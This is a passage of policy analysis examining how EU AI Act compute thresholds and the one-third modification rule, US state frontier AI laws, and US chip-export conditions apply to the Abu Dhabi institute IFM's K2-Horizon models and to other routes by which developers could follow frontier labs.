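The counted total is about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a quarter of the threshold. It leaves out reinforcement learning, discarded examples and the extra compute needed to process long documents. Even if every document in mid-training and fine-tuning had been 512,000 tokens long, and all the synthetic data had been private, the total would stay below 6 × 10²⁴. Reinforcement learning lasted under five days and is unlikely to raise the total to the threshold.

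The exemption for a teacher model's training compute matters most to a fast follower. Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters, so Moonshot would have crossed the threshold after about 16 trillion training tokens, fewer than most of the K2-Horizon models were trained on. IFM could use K3 as a teacher without counting any of that compute in its own total. If IFM had started from K3's weights instead, the guidelines would have counted all of it. The guidelines also treat published data oddly. Generating 9 trillion tokens with K3 would take nearly a fifth of the threshold compute, but a developer could remove that compute from its total by putting the text online.

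Compute is also a poor measure of capability among IFM's own models. The 32-billion-parameter model used about twice as much compute in pre-training as the flagship, although the flagship is the more capable agent. The Commission accepts that compute is an imperfect measure and can designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. K2-Horizon is too far behind for that, so the threshold probably classifies it correctly.

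The threshold may need to change, but people disagree about what it is for. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass it within months and reported that experts and EU governments wanted an update. A single threshold can't both cover only the leaders, which requires raising it as they spend more, and catch a fixed dangerous ability, which requires lowering it as the ability takes less compute to reach. If training compute requirements halve every nine months, an ability that once took 10²⁵ FLOP takes a tenth as much two and a half years later.

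### Adapted models and the one-third rule

A developer that adapts someone else's model becomes its legal provider only if it changes the model significantly. The Commission usually counts a change as significant if it took more than a third as much compute as training the original model.

K2 Think falls far short of that threshold. It builds on the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, which Alibaba trained on up to 18 trillion tokens, using about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. To reach the threshold, IFM would have had to use a third of that compute, 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 6 trillion tokens. Even 100 billion tokens of further training would have fallen short by a factor of sixty. The largest adapted Jais model came closer, with 330 billion tokens of Arabic, about a sixth of the 2 trillion tokens Meta used for Llama 2.

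If a modifier can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the limit is instead a third of 10²³ FLOP, or a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original model carries systemic risk. For a 32-billion-parameter model without systemic risk, the limit would equal training on about 170 billion tokens.

The rule allows the most compute for adapting the strongest base models. If Kimi K3 took at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train, a Gulf developer could use more than 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to adapt it without exceeding one-third of the original training compute. That is more than the total compute counted for K2-Horizon's flagship. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that those who modify a model will become providers only in exceptional cases.

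The lenient one-third threshold makes sense for a small company that tunes a model to answer customers' letters. It suits safety less well, because very little training can remove a model's refusals. But the threshold is only indicative. The underlying test is whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, so the Commission could argue that a modification that used little compute meets that test.

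IFM trained K2-Horizon from random weights, so the one-third rule does not apply. IFM is the provider if its release counts as commercial activity, which is debatable for a free download from a university. Five of the six models exceed 10²³ FLOP, the Commission's usual sign of a general-purpose model, and being based in Abu Dhabi does not exempt IFM. Because the models have free licences, IFM does not have to prepare the technical documentation or appoint the European representative that the Act otherwise requires. It would still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Building an independent model therefore brings duties that adapting Qwen did not.

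The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, although amendments in July delayed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). It can demand information, order a recall and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reported in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The guidelines are not binding, so a court could count the compute differently.

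### American state laws

California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. K2-Horizon's flagship used about a fortieth of the threshold amount.

New York's RAISE Act has the same threshold and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) reports that every developer above the threshold must publish information about its models and report critical incidents, but only those with annual revenue over $500 million, including affiliates, must register and publish a safety framework. A research institute might not have to register or publish a framework even if it trained a huge model. Illinois's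 law also starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

A Gulf developer could cross the American threshold with a single ninety-day run on chips the US government has already approved. It is unclear whether a state could enforce its law against an institute in Abu Dhabi that only posts weights online.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes these laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. They require developers to explain how they handle severe risks, but they aren't aimed at diffusion and don't forbid developers to publish their weights. Congress has not passed a comprehensive law, though the state laws let developers follow equivalent federal standards if any appear, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws*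 (2026).

### Conditions on exported chips

Washington has more direct influence over Gulf developers through chips. Its public conditions concern who owns the chips, who uses them and whether they could end up serving China:

| Measure | Public terms |
|---|---|
| US–UAE campus plan, May 2025 | Checks on users, with the compute reserved for American cloud companies and other approved providers |
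| Approvals for G42 and Humain, November 2025 | Security and reporting requirements |
| US–Saudi AI memorandum, November 2025 | Protection of American technology from foreign influence |
| Licence exemption for the UAE, July 2026 | Named recipients only; G42 and Core42 must become American or apply again by April 2027 |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | A licence for chips that will give Chinese companies more than a small amount of compute |

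None of these terms requires a developer to test its models for dangerous abilities, keep their refusals intact or withhold their weights. The government has not published the detailed conditions of each approval, so they may include private safety terms. Good data-centre security protects any unreleased model stored there from theft, but IFM publishes its weights.

The US government came closer to controlling models in January 2025, when the Biden administration issued a rule restricting exports of closed weights for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That May, the Trump administration announced that it would scrap the rule, which in any case exempted openly published weights.

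The US government could add safety terms if G42 and Core42 apply again, for example by requiring dangerous-capability tests before any release of weights. Companies that sell chips often respond to such proposals by warning that China will offer the same deal without conditions. When Toner described this argument to 80,000 Hours, the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that China can't make the chips, and Toner agreed. That objection will get weaker if Chinese factories catch up.

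A bigger limitation is that the developer needs only a small part of its chips to follow IFM, so conditions on the next shipment work only if the developer wants more chips, and they don't affect models already online. Toner similarly calls chip controls useless against someone with eight chips in a basement but a realistic way to limit the number of world-class clusters.

The existing controls reach the routes unevenly:

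| Route | Supplier's licence or terms | EU compute rules | US state laws | Chip-export conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapting an open-weight model | Weakly, through naming and commercial clauses | Rarely, because of the one-third rule | Only for an enormous training run | Only if the developer needs many new chips |
| Training on open models' outputs | Weakly | Count the student's training and private data, but not the teacher's training | Only above 10²⁶ FLOP | Only if the developer needs many new chips |
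| Training on closed models' outputs | Yes, through contracts and account checks | As for open teachers | Only above 10²⁶ FLOP | Not directly, though a dispute could endanger approvals |
| Pre-training on synthetic data | Depends on the teacher | Basic duties for K2-Horizon; systemic-risk duties above 10²⁵ FLOP | Only above 10²⁶ FLOP | Yes, but the public terms don't cover model safety |
| Hiring foreign teams | No; employment and trade-secret law apply instead | No | No | Not directly, though Chinese ties could affect approvals |
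| Using AI agents as researchers | Yes for closed agents, weakly for open ones | No, unless their work adds to a model's counted compute | No, with the same exception | Yes for agents on the developer's own new chips |
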